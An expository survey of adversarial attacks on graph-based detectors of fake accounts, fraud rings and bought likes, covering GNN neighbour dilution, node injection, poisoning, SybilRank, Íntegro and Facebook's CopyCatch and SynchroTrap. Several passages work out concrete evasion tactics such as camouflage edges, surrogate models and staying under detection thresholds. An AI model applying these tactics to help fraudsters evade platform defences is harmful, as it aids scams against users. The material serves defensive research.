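# Attacks on graph-based detectors of fake accounts, fraud and fake news

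## How graph-based detectors work and what an attacker can change

A graph is a network of nodes joined in pairs by edges. On a social network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are friendships. In a bank's records the edges may be transfers, and on a review site an edge may join a customer to a product. Social platforms, review sites, banks and insurers search such graphs for fake accounts, fraudulent payments and organised campaigns. Facebook removed 1.3 billion fake accounts in 2021, Instagram 95 million and Twitter 20 million, according to the survey *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025).

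The two authors also explain why a platform would look at connections as well as profiles and posts. Someone running a fake account can write a convincing name, biography and stream of messages, and generative AI has made this easier. A friendship is harder to forge because another person has to accept it. Graph-based detectors rely on this difference, but it gives only partial protection. Fraudsters can still change the graph from which the detector computes its scores by opening accounts, choosing whom to approach and dropping ties with one another.

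### Why abuse shows up in connections

Security researchers call a fake account a Sybil when it is one of many that a single operator runs. Running many accounts takes money and time, and operators leave traces when they try to save either. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes two such traces at the payment service Alipay. Operators own few devices, so many of their accounts sign up or log in on the same ones. In a week of Alipay data, malicious accounts clustered around particular devices, while normal accounts were scattered. Operators also work to short deadlines, so their accounts act in bursts. Newly registered malicious accounts were active only briefly, while normal ones were active evenly over the following days.

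Detectors can also link accounts by IP address. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a system that links two accounts when they use the same address within a short time window, then looks at the size of the cluster each account belongs to. Genuine customers of the same website rarely share an address at nearly the same time. An operator could avoid these links by giving every account its own address, but would have to pay for the addresses, so the detector makes fraud more expensive even when it is evaded.

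Accounts can also promote the same things. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs*, published in 2018, distinguishes two graphs that an investigator can build, and fraudulent accounts act in sync in both. One graph links accounts to the resources they use. The other links them to the things whose ranking a fraudster wants to raise, such as products on Amazon or users to follow on Twitter.

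Genuine users turn down many friend requests from strangers, so fake accounts tend to be linked to each other. The tendency of linked nodes to be of the same kind is called homophily, and most graph detectors rely on it. Researchers measure it as the share of edges whose ends have the same label. An edge between a fake account and a genuine one is called an attack edge, and the more of these an operator obtains, the lower the graph's homophily.

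A shared link is evidence of fraud, but not proof, because people also share office networks and family phones for innocent reasons. One connected group that Liu and colleagues drew from the Alipay data had 210 nodes, of which 20 were normal accounts, 7 were malicious accounts and the rest were devices of six types. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, notes that a shared device is stronger evidence of collusion than a single payment, so a model that treats the two links as the same loses information. *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (2020) compared graphs of shared devices, payments and friendships, and built its detector on the shared devices.

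### Three families of detector

Score propagation starts with a few accounts whose status moderators already know and spreads that information along the edges. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) describes the versions based on random walks, in which known fakes start with a score of 1, known genuine accounts with 0 and all others with 0.5. In each round, every node passes its score to its neighbours in proportion to the edge weights and adds up the scores it receives. If attack edges are scarce, a random walk that starts at a genuine account seldom crosses into the fake region, so short walks mostly end at genuine accounts. The security literature also calls this family of methods collective classification. Some of its members instead use belief propagation, which treats each edge as probabilistic evidence that its two ends share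 a label.

Other detectors look for unusually dense groups, without needing labels. Density is usually the total weight of the nodes and edges inside a group, divided by the number of nodes. A graph has too many possible groups to check them all, so the standard method, called peeling, removes the node that contributes the least weight, recomputes the density, and repeats until no nodes remain. It then returns the densest set it found. In a six-node example from *Dupin* (Jiang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the density starts at 2.33, rises to 2.75 after two loosely attached nodes are removed, and then falls, so the method returns the remaining four. For the common density measures, peeling always finds a group at least half as dense as the densest one. Jiang and colleagues worked with Grab, a ride-hailing, food-delivery and payments company in Southeast Asia, where ordinary coupon use forms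 large, sparse groups and coupon abuse forms small ones in which the same customers and merchants trade repeatedly. FRAUDAR, a well-known variant of peeling, gives less weight to links to popular products, since any account may have them.

An operator can lower a group's density by adding accounts. If 100 units of money pass among four accounts, the group carries 25 per account, but the same sum spread over twenty accounts gives only 5. *Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for tracing money flows at Grab, where investigators face this problem too. They can set a minimum group size so that the search returns a ring's peripheral accounts along with its core.

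A graph neural network, or GNN, classifies a node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. Features are the numbers that describe an account, such as its age or how often it posts. One round of a simple GNN looks like this:

$$h_v = \sigma\left(W_0\,x_v + W_1\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u\right)$$

Here $x_v$ is the list of features of node $v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, so the fraction and sum together average over the neighbours. The matrices $W_0$ and $W_1$ hold weights learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The result $h_v$ is a new description of the node. A second round, run on the new descriptions, brings in neighbours of neighbours, and a last step turns each node's description into a score. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim study a version with a separate $W$ for every kind of edge in *When Is a Relation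 Worth Trusting?* (2026), which lets the network weigh a shared device differently from a shared product. Liu and colleagues deployed a GNN at Alipay, where it found tens of thousands of malicious accounts a day. GNNs built for fraud detection also have a step that selects which neighbours to include.

### How added neighbours dilute a score

The averaging step is the easiest to attack, as a simple detector with one suspicion value per account can show. The detector scores each account as half its own suspicion value plus half the mean of its neighbours' values, and flags any score of 0.6 or higher.

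An account whose own suspicion is 0.8 and whose four neighbours are all fakes at 0.9 scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85, well above the threshold. If the operator links it to eight ordinary users at 0.1, the mean over its twelve neighbours falls to (4 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1) / 12, or about 0.37. The account's score drops to 0.58 and it passes the detector, although its own suspicion and its links to the four fakes have not changed. Edges or features that a fraudster adds to resemble genuine users are called camouflage.

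If the same account instead has forty neighbours at 0.9, the detector still flags it after the attacker adds the same eight ordinary neighbours. Its score is again 0.85 before the attack, but the neighbours' mean falls only to about 0.77 and the score to 0.78. To escape detection, the attacker must bring the mean below 0.4, which takes more than five ordinary neighbours for every three at 0.9. The account with four neighbours at 0.9 therefore needs seven ordinary ones, and the account with forty needs 67.

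The same is true of a single added edge, which lowers the score by 0.08 when the account has four neighbours and by 0.01 when it has forty. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove an upper bound on how far one added edge can shift a node's score in real message-passing networks. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of neighbours the node already has. Nodes with few neighbours are therefore the most vulnerable, especially those with none, because one new edge then supplies the whole neighbourhood. New accounts and members of small rings usually have few neighbours. Before turning to a GNN, Liu and colleagues scored each Alipay account by the size of its connected group, which was accurate for the largest groups and much less accurate for small ones.

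Changing the account itself is less effective in this example. With four neighbours at 0.9, the operator would have to lower the account's own suspicion from 0.8 to below 0.3 for it to pass. An account that exists to send spam may be unable to do that and still serve its purpose.

This form of dilution depends on taking a mean. The Alipay network instead takes a sum within each type of device, because the number of accounts linked to a device is itself a signal. In the toy case, adding the eight ordinary users would raise the neighbours' total from 3.6 to 4.4. But a trained network that uses sums can still learn to give genuine-looking neighbours a negative weight, as evidence of innocence, and then each one added helps the fraudster.

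### What an attacker can control

Researchers classify attacks first by what the attacker changes. In edge rewiring, the attacker adds, deletes or redirects edges between existing nodes. In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features and edges. The attacker can also alter the features of existing nodes. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe an attack that leaves every edge unchanged and adjusts numerical features such as an account's follower and post counts, keeping each within the range found in the original data so that the values look plausible.

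Injecting new nodes is often a more realistic threat than changing existing parts of a graph. Changing existing parts requires permission, as *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) points out, and widespread changes may set off alarms. An attacker can open a new account without controlling or changing anyone else's. In the threat model of *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), the attacker controls the new node's features and edges but not the existing nodes around it.

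Edges between two genuine users are the hardest for an attacker to change, because a fraudster cannot create or delete one without taking over one of the two accounts. According to Liu and colleagues, the intuition behind graph-based detection is that an attacker can disguise individual accounts but cannot control how they interact with normal ones. Wang and Gong assign a cost to changing each edge. The cost is lowest between two of the attacker's own accounts, and higher both between one of those accounts and a genuine account the attacker has compromised and between two users outside the attacker's control. Some published attacks nevertheless assume that any edge can be changed, and Bahi doubts that real adversaries have that freedom. Results from such experiments are better read as a worst case than as a forecast.

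How far this protects a platform depends on what an edge means there. A friendship requires both people's consent, but one person can usually follow an account or review a product alone. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim observe that reviewing a popular product creates an edge with almost no effort. If a graph links all reviews of the same product, a single fake review becomes a neighbour of every genuine one. The fraudster thereby changes the neighbourhood from which the detector computes each genuine review's score, without altering any edge between genuine reviews.

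*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) simulates a money launderer in a payment network who can redirect only a set fraction of illicit transfers, and only to accounts that already take part in laundering.

### What an attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole detector, including its learned weights, and can calculate exactly which change lowers a score the most. This setting fits an insider, or a defender who wants to know the worst that could happen, which is why the laundering experiment assumes it. In the grey-box setting, the attacker has partial information, such as the type of detector but not its weights. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines the black-box setting as one where the attacker sees only the input data and sometimes the detector's verdicts.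 An outsider who can see little beyond the public graph is close to this setting.

The labels each cover many different cases, and Wang and Gong instead ask separately whether the attacker knows the detector's parameters, the accounts it learned from, and the complete graph. An outsider to a social network might know none of these and still have useful information, since a program that visits public profiles can collect part of the friendship graph.

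Outsiders who cannot see the real detector can train a stand-in, called a surrogate model. They gather what part of the graph they can, label some nodes (they know at least which accounts are their own), and train a detector of a plausible type. Then they work out which changes would fool the surrogate and make those changes on the real graph. The method works to the extent that the two detectors make similar mistakes, which is plausible because both use the same graph structure. It may still fail, since the platform may hold data that outsiders never see, such as device identifiers and login times. Defenders can also use simulated attacks for adversarial training, in which they train the detector on altered graphs in the hope that it learns to withstand similar changes.

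### When the attack happens

An evasion attack changes the graph after the detector has been trained, so that the detector misclassifies the altered accounts. A poisoning attack changes the training data, so that the detector learns to make errors. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls evasion easier, because having bots send friend requests on Facebook is simpler than gaining access to Facebook's training process.

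*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), on the other hand, describes poisoning as often the more practical attack on graphs. The disagreement has much to do with how graph detectors learn. Many of them train and make predictions on the same graph, in which only some nodes are labelled. An edge that a fraudster adds today therefore becomes training data at the next retraining, without any break-in. Labels can also be corrupted without a break-in. The detector in *Feature-Context Consistency* learns what is normal from accounts that have drawn no abuse report after a waiting period, so fake accounts that avoid reports for that long would be used as examples of normal behaviour. The paper treats attacks on training as out of scope.

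Attacks can also be untargeted, aiming to lower the detector's overall accuracy, or targeted, aiming to change how it classifies particular nodes. Fraudsters mostly have reason to prefer targeted attacks, since they only need their own accounts to go undetected.

### How experiments measure success and cost

The usual measure of such an attack is the false negative rate, which is the share of fake accounts that the detector misses. If the detector catches 45 of an operator's 50 fake accounts before the attack and only 5 after it, the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The rate after an attack means little without the rate before it, because a weak detector may already have been missing most of the accounts.

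A defender could always lower the rate by flagging more accounts. In the toy example, moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.55 would catch the disguised account at 0.58. But a lower threshold can also raise the false positive rate, the share of genuine accounts that the detector flags. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and one in a hundred is fake. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector would flag 9,900 genuine users and catch at most 10,000 fakes. Human reviewers can look at only so many alerts, and customers complain when their payments are frozen.

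Experiments give the attacker a budget, a limit on the number or total cost of node or edge changes, because any detector fails if the attacker may change everything. Bahi gives the standard form, in which the attacker looks for the graph on which the detector errs most among all graphs reachable from the original with at most a given number of changes. Wang and Gong instead fix the goal, a false negative rate of 1 for the accounts the attacker wants to protect, and look for the set of edge changes that achieves it at the lowest total cost. They also cap the number of changes at any one node, since social networks often limit how many friends a user may have.

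Counting every edge as equal can mislead. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim assign each kind of edge its own cost to the attacker, with separate costs for adding and deleting, and then test whether a detector that uses the graph still beats the same detector using features alone. A graph may well help on clean data, but under attack, the detectors trained on clean graphs did worse than their graph-free counterparts in 58 of 90 settings across six graphs. The two researchers chose these costs as scenarios and did not observe them among fraudsters, so the count shows how fragile the advantage can be but is weak evidence of how often real platforms lose it.

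## Fake accounts in the friendship networks of Tuenti and Renren

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), the first defences to search friendship graphs for Sybils, or fake accounts, assume that fakes can befriend one another freely but that few genuine users will befriend them. Few friendships, called attack edges, should therefore connect the fake part of the graph to the genuine part. Two large measurements, of the Spanish network Tuenti and the Chinese network Renren, gave conflicting answers on whether fake accounts behave this way in practice.

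### What the first defences detected

SybilLimit lets one user check another without any central list of accounts. *SoK*, a survey of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013), explains the test. Both users take many short random walks through the graph and note the last friendship each walk crossed. The first user accepts the second if their two lists share a friendship. In a network with a million friendships, two genuine users who take 1,000 walks each have about a 63 per cent chance of a match, and more walks make a match almost certain. A fake account's walks mostly end among other fakes, so its list rarely matches a genuine user's.

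The walks must be long enough to end almost anywhere in the genuine part and short enough that few of them cross an attack edge. The designers therefore assumed that genuine friendship networks are "fast mixing", meaning that a walk of about log *n* steps among *n* users ends at a practically random place. For ten million users, that is about 23 steps.

Many real networks consist of communities with few links between them, and a walk that starts in one community may not leave it in 23 steps. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) turned the output of SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two later schemes into rankings of accounts, and ran all four on a synthetic network of two communities with 256 members each. The order within each community differed between rankings, but all of them put the trusted user's own community first. In effect, the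 schemes were finding the local community around the trusted user. An ordinary community-finding algorithm that was not designed to detect fake accounts did about as well.

A genuine user in another community can therefore look just like a fake. Viswanath and colleagues gradually rewired a 512-member network into two communities while keeping each member's number of friends the same. At each step they connected 256 fakes to the network with 40 attack edges and measured how often each scheme ranked a random genuine account above a random fake. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. All four schemes ended up close to 0.5. The placement of attack edges also mattered. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, fakes that placed the same number of links close to the trusted user ranked above genuine users more often than below them.

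### How SybilRank spreads trust

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank for a network's operator, who sees the whole graph and employs people to check accounts. SybilRank ranks the accounts, and moderators check them starting with the lowest-ranked. Cao and colleagues did not think any automatic verdict was accurate enough to suspend users without a human check.

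The operator first chooses seeds, which are accounts known to be genuine. A community-finding algorithm divides the graph, staff inspect a few random accounts in each community, and those that pass become seeds. Spreading the seeds over many communities addresses the weakness that Viswanath and colleagues had found. The operator then divides a fixed total of trust equally among the seeds.

In each round, every account gives away all its trust in equal parts to its friends and keeps whatever its friends give it:

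$$T_i(v) = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{T_{i-1}(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

Here $T_i(v)$ is the trust of account $v$ after round $i$, $N(v)$ is the set of its friends, and $\deg(u)$ is the number of friends that $u$ has. The total trust never changes. If the process ran long enough, each account's trust would become proportional to its number of friends, whether it was genuine or fake, and the ranking would be useless. SybilRank therefore stops after about log *n* rounds, which is enough for trust to even out among genuine users but too few for much of it to reach fake accounts through the few friendships that connect the two groups.

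The last step divides each account's trust by its number of friends. Popular accounts collect more trust because more friends pass it to them, so without this step a well-connected fake would outrank a genuine user with few friends. The division also stops operators from gaining anything by linking their fakes more densely. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, extra links among the fakes improved the ranking, because links to genuine users then made up a smaller share of the fakes' links.

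Cao and colleagues give a small example with five genuine accounts, four fakes and one attack edge. Two of the genuine accounts are seeds and start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the genuine accounts hold between 30 and 48 units per friend and the fakes between 5 and 18. The genuine account with 30 is the one that befriended a fake. After more than 50 rounds, every account would hold about 27 units per friend.

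### The bound on undetected fakes

If an operator places *g* attack edges at random in a fast-mixing network, SybilRank provably limits the number of fakes that rank above genuine users to the order of *g* log *n*, or log *n* per attack edge.

Trust can reach the fakes only through attack edges. Once trust has evened out among genuine users, each holds roughly the same amount *t* per friend, so about *t* crosses each attack edge in a round. Over log *n* rounds, *g* attack edges pass about *g* × log *n* × *t* to the fakes. A fake needs at least *t* to rank level with genuine users, even if it has only one friend, so only about *g* log *n* fakes can rank that high, however the operator arranges them.

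The bound depends on the number of attack edges and the size of the network, not on the number of fakes. With 100 attack edges in a network of 11 million accounts, the bound is about 2,300 fakes, up to a constant factor, whether the operator runs five thousand accounts or five million. The guarantee is strong against an operator with many fakes and few genuine friends. But if each fake has its own attack edge, the bound exceeds the total number of fakes and guarantees nothing. In practice the ranking weakens with fewer attack edges than that. When Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 simulated fakes to a Facebook sample of 10,000 users, 1,500 attack edges were enough to cut the chance that a genuine account outranked a fake to about 70 per cent.

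### The trial at Tuenti

Tuenti had 14 full-time employees checking suspicious accounts. They worked mainly from user reports, about 12,000 of which each day concerned abusive accounts. Only about 5 per cent of the accounts they inspected were fake.

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti's complete friendship graph from August 2011, which had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. All 2,000 accounts that moderators inspected at the bottom of the ranking were fake. Further up, moderators inspected 100 random accounts from every block of 50,000. All the accounts they sampled in the lowest block were fake, as were about 90 per cent across the lowest 200,000 accounts. Above that, the share of fakes fell to about half and then to about a tenth. Cao and colleagues estimated that moderators would need about 570 working hours to find 180,000 fakes by following the ranking, and about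 10,300 hours by following user reports.

These hit rates measure how much of the moderators' time goes to accounts that are actually fake, but not how many fakes ranked higher and escaped. Cao and colleagues had an estimate of that number, but Tuenti kept it confidential. Before the trial, the researchers cut friendships from the best-connected accounts, because some of Tuenti's fakes had extremely large numbers of friends. This removed some of the attack edges that SybilRank handles worst. They also set aside the newest accounts, because genuine newcomers have few friends and would rank low.

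### What the fakes on Renren looked like

Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied 667,723 fake accounts that Renren, a Facebook-like network with 220 million users, had caught by February 2011. Only 20 per cent of the fakes had at least one other fake among their friends. The rest had befriended only genuine users, though elsewhere the paper gives their share as over 70 per cent rather than 80.

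The minority of fake accounts that were friends with other fakes did not form tight clusters either. They fell into 7,094 connected groups, 98 per cent of which had fewer than ten members. The largest group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 friendships among them and 9.8 million attack edges, or about 155 per fake. In every group, attack edges outnumbered the links between fakes. Community-based detectors look for dense clusters with few links to the outside, and none of these groups fit that pattern.

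Yang and colleagues concluded that most links between fakes were accidental. In a sample of 1,000 fakes from the largest group, links to other fakes appeared at random points in each account's history, whereas an operator linking fakes deliberately would do it first, so that later targets saw an account with friends. Operators sent their requests to popular users, who are more likely to accept strangers. A successful fake becomes popular itself, so other operators' software sometimes targets it, and fakes accept almost every request.

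Genuine users on Renren accepted only 26 per cent of the friend requests that fakes sent, while requests from genuine users succeeded 79 per cent of the time. But sending a request takes almost no effort, so operators made up for the refusals by sending more.

In a variant of Cao and colleagues' small example, a single fake replaces the four fakes and befriends three of the five genuine accounts, none of them a seed. After four rounds, the fake holds 38 units of trust per friend and the genuine accounts hold between 32 and 41, so the fake ranks second of the six.

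The Renren fakes were rarely friends with each other, so Yang and colleagues drew a second graph that linked two fakes if they had shared the same blog post or video. Among the 237,205 fakes that had shared anything, 97 per cent had a link to another fake, and more than half had shared exactly the same items as another fake. Accounts with similar content also tended to post it on the same day. The operators had avoided friendships between their accounts, but linked them in this graph by sending out the same advertisements.

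### The dispute over attack edges

Yang and colleagues first published the Renren findings in 2011. Cao and colleagues replied that Tuenti was different because people could join it only by invitation, so every fake account started with at least one friend, the account that invited it. Cao and colleagues also found that the fakes in Tuenti were densely linked to one another.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the fakes they examined were the ones SybilRank had ranked lowest, which are bound to have few genuine friends. Yang and colleagues' sample is also biased. About 15 per cent of it came from their own detector, which looks for accounts whose friends do not know one another and would tend to miss a tight cluster of fakes. But Renren found the remaining 85 per cent in ways such as spam content, shared IP addresses and user complaints, and none of these obviously favours fakes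 without fake friends. The Renren evidence is therefore the better guide to how fakes in general behaved, at least on that network.

Alvisi and colleagues examined how many attack edges it takes for the bottleneck between genuine and fake accounts to disappear. They started with a Facebook network of 63,392 people, added an exact copy to represent the fake accounts, and had the fakes send as many friend requests as the original network had friendships, about 817,000. When genuine users accepted one request in a hundred, the tightest bottleneck in the combined graph was about a quarter as wide as the tightest in the original network, a difference large enough to detect. When they accepted one in ten, it was as wide as in the original, and the overall shape of the graph no longer revealed an attack.

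Alvisi and colleagues also simulated the Renren pattern, in which isolated fakes each have many attack edges, and tested five detectors on it, including SybilGuard, SybilLimit and a newer method of their own choosing with proven guarantees. The chance that a random genuine account outranked a random fake ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, so all five did worse than random guessing. They compared such defences to the Maginot line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

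### Adding refused requests to the graph

A friendship graph records only accepted requests, but the network's operator also has records of refused ones, which can help identify fake accounts. Yang and colleagues built a simple detector for Renren that flags an account if it sends requests often, fewer than half of them are accepted, and its friends are seldom friends with each other. In a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 genuine accounts, it caught 98.7 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the genuine users. Renren deployed a version with undisclosed thresholds in August 2010 and used it to ban nearly 100,000 accounts in six months.

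An operator can respond by having fakes befriend one another, since those requests always succeed. If genuine users accept 26 per cent of requests and a fake must keep its overall acceptance rate at 50 per cent, it must send about 33 of every 100 requests to other fakes. The other 67 add about 17 genuine friends, so 50 are accepted in total. The fakes then have about twice as many links to each other as attack edges, so they form the kind of cluster that the older defences were designed to find. Alvisi and colleagues also argued that even a crude check on acceptance rates can push operators towards attacks that random walks can detect.

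Yang and colleagues simulated fake accounts sending friend requests on the Renren network of Peking University, which had 170,000 users. When 1,000 fakes had sent 100 requests each, a community-finding algorithm put all of them into one group, and 99.4 per cent of that group was fake. When they had sent 2,000 requests each, the algorithm still put all the fakes into one group, but more than a third of its members were genuine users. An operator could therefore build up friendships before sending any spam, and any action against the group would then affect many genuine users.

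Yang and colleagues proposed a further measure for this case, the share of a group's requests to outsiders that the outsiders accept. This share is low for a group of fakes, because their successful requests go mostly to one another, and in the simulations it clearly separated fake groups from genuine ones. Renren also limited each account to 50 requests a day, so a daily search would have several days to find a group before its fakes blended in. The combined defence had been tested only in simulation, since no real operator had yet tried to evade it.

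### Weighting friendships by likely victims

*Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) accepts that fakes can befriend many real users and focuses on those users, whom it calls victims. Fakes can disguise their own behaviour but do not control their victims', so a model that predicts victims is harder to fool than one that predicts fakes.

Íntegro first trains a classifier on genuine users who accepted or refused requests from known fakes. It uses cheap features such as a user's number of friends and the time since the last profile update. The classifier gives each user a probability *p* of being a victim. The system then lowers the weight of every friendship that involves a likely victim, meaning someone whose *p* is at least 0.5:

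$$w(u,v) = \min\{1,\; 2\,(1-\max\{p(u),\,p(v)\})\}$$

A friendship with a user whose *p* is 0.95 gets a weight of 0.1, and a friendship between two unlikely victims keeps a weight of 1. After that, Íntegro works like SybilRank, except that accounts pass on trust in proportion to the weights. In the bound on undetected fakes, the sum of the attack edges' weights replaces their number *g*, so ten attack edges that each weigh 0.1 count as one. If the classifier can't tell victims from other users and gives everyone a *p* of 0.5, all weights are 1 and the result is the same as SybilRank's.

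Íntegro's victim classifier does not need to be very accurate. The probability that it scored a random victim above a random non-victim was 0.70 on Facebook data and 0.76 on Tuenti data. In simulated attacks on Facebook samples, Íntegro still ranked genuine accounts above fakes more than 92 per cent of the time as the number of attack edges grew, while SybilRank's rate fell towards 70 per cent.

Boshmaf and colleagues then ran both systems on Tuenti's active users in February 2014. Of the 20,000 accounts that each system ranked lowest, 95 per cent were fake for Íntegro and 43 per cent for SybilRank. In SybilRank's 2011 trial, almost all the accounts at the bottom of the ranking had been fake. The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the two trials. The 2011 trial cut friendships from accounts with more than 800 friends and included many dormant accounts, while the 2014 trial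 did neither. Some fakes that SybilRank ranked well up the list in 2014 had more than 300 friends, compared with an average of 254 per user. Fakes with many genuine friends therefore existed on Tuenti too, even though it was invitation-only, which weakens Cao and colleagues' argument that the network was an exception.

Fakes cannot change how their victims behave, but their operators can choose whom to approach, which leaves a gap in Íntegro. An operator who targets people unlike earlier victims may get more refusals, but each friendship won will carry nearly full weight. The proof of the bound assumes that operators pick their victims at random. Boshmaf and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier regularly as the kinds of people who accept fakes change.

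Both systems are also vulnerable to attack edges near the seeds. Trust is most concentrated in the first rounds, so an attack edge close to a seed passes far more trust to the fakes than one elsewhere. In simulations where the fakes were within a few steps of every seed, both systems ranked accounts poorly. Íntegro did slightly worse than SybilRank because its low weights slow trust in both directions, so trust that reached the fakes was less likely to flow back. Operators can guard against this by choosing many seeds at random and replacing them regularly, so that attackers have to guess which accounts are seeds.

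Neither system can judge new accounts, because a genuine newcomer has few friends and looks much like an isolated fake. Íntegro excluded everyone who had joined Tuenti in the previous 30 days. When moderators checked 100 of these accounts, they found 6 fakes, the most successful of which had already befriended 103 genuine users. Facebook later built a detector for new users, SybilEdge, which can judge them after only a few friend requests, according to *Friend or Faux* (2020).

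## Bought likes and followers on Facebook and Twitter

Anyone can like a Facebook Page, the public profile of a business or organisation, or follow most Twitter or Instagram accounts without approval. Detectors of bought likes and followers therefore cannot rely on genuine users to reject fake accounts, as friendship-based detectors do. Instead, they look for the pattern that sellers create by using the same accounts to fill many orders.

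### Why sellers reuse their accounts

According to *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (Shah, Beutel and colleagues, 2014), customers pay for popularity because it can bring more advertising clicks and sales. A user can like a Page only once, so a seller who promises 1,000 likes needs 1,000 accounts. Facebook's other defences make it hard to fake or hijack accounts in bulk, so sellers use the same accounts for many customers.

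Suppose 50 customers each order 1,000 likes. A seller with 1,000 accounts has to make every account like all 50 Pages. In a table with one row per account and one column per Page, these likes fill a solid block of 50,000 cells. A seller with 10,000 accounts needs only five likes from each, so the same 50,000 likes fill a tenth of a block ten times as large. To make the block sparser, a seller has to pay for more accounts.

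Orders also come with deadlines. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, cite advertised jobs that ask for a set number of likes within a set number of days. Sellers also have to pay for the machines that run their accounts, or use infected computers, which they lose when someone cleans them. Like the malicious accounts at Alipay, theirs therefore tend to act in bursts and from few machines or IP addresses. In one week of Facebook data, 450 accounts that posted photos promoting diet pills switched among a small set of IP addresses. On Instagram, 1,000 accounts sampled from one campaign followed the same users in batches, with idle periods in between.

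### CopyCatch and the time window

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook ran regularly to find such groups. The system flags a group of accounts if enough of them liked enough of the same Pages and the group's likes on each Page fell within a short time window. Each Page has its own window, so the group may have liked one Page in January and another in July. An account counts as a member if it matches the group on most of the Pages.

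Facebook has too many accounts and Pages to check every possible group, so CopyCatch starts from likes picked at random. For each one, it collects the accounts that liked the same Page at about the same time and looks for other Pages that many of them also liked together. It keeps the Pages with the most overlap, collects the accounts again, and repeats this for a few rounds. Beutel and colleagues could have started from accounts Facebook already suspected, but that would have built in assumptions about attackers that a seller might exploit.

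The paper calculates the limits on a seller who fills each order with as many accounts as possible, using made-up thresholds of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week. If the seller has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers, all 1,000 accounts can like the first four Pages, because a group needs five Pages in common to be suspicious. From the fifth Page on, only 19 accounts can like each Page in any one week. The seller can therefore deliver 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 likes at once, out of 100,000 ordered. After that, each Page can gain fewer than three likes a day. Pausing between orders does not help, because the likes on the first four Pages still count when the next order arrives.

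A seller who planned the orders better could deliver more than the simple strategy does. Finding the maximum is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which was still unsolved in general when Beutel and colleagues wrote. The best known upper limit was too loose to be useful for realistic numbers of accounts and Pages. Beutel and colleagues took the problem's difficulty as a sign that good attacks are hard to find. But a seller could exceed the worked numbers with any plan that beats the simple strategy, even if it isn't the best one.

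On Facebook's data, CopyCatch processed up to 10.4 billion likes. To see how much it missed, Beutel and colleagues ran it 20 times from different random starting points. After the eleventh run, only about 13 per cent of the accounts caught in each run were new, which suggests that the runs had found most of the groups that fitted the definition. In an artificial graph with planted attacks, a single run found nearly all the accounts in the larger attacks but often missed attacks that only just met the thresholds.

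Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups caught in February 2013 and found that all 22 had used deceit. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial error rate. If one group in ten were innocent, a random sample of 22 would include none about one time in ten. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions produced the likes in 13 groups, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or tricked users, so most of the groups worked through real people's accounts. Facebook barred the accounts it caught from liking Pages for a month and removed some of their likes from the previous month.

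### SynchroTrap and repeated actions

CopyCatch relies on each user being able to like a Page only once. Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap for Facebook and Instagram to also cover actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos from the same IP address. SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as the IP address used or the user followed. Two accounts' actions match if they share the object and happen within, say, an hour of each other.

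The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions either account took. If one account followed ten users in a week, another followed eight, and six of the follows match, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. SynchroTrap draws an edge between two accounts if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats each connected group as a possible campaign. An account needs only one sufficiently similar partner to join a group, so chance matches could pull in genuine users. Facebook therefore discarded groups of fewer than about 200 accounts.

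The table gives the results for August 2013. Facebook's security team checked random samples of the accounts to estimate the share that were malicious.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts caught | Share confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
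| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

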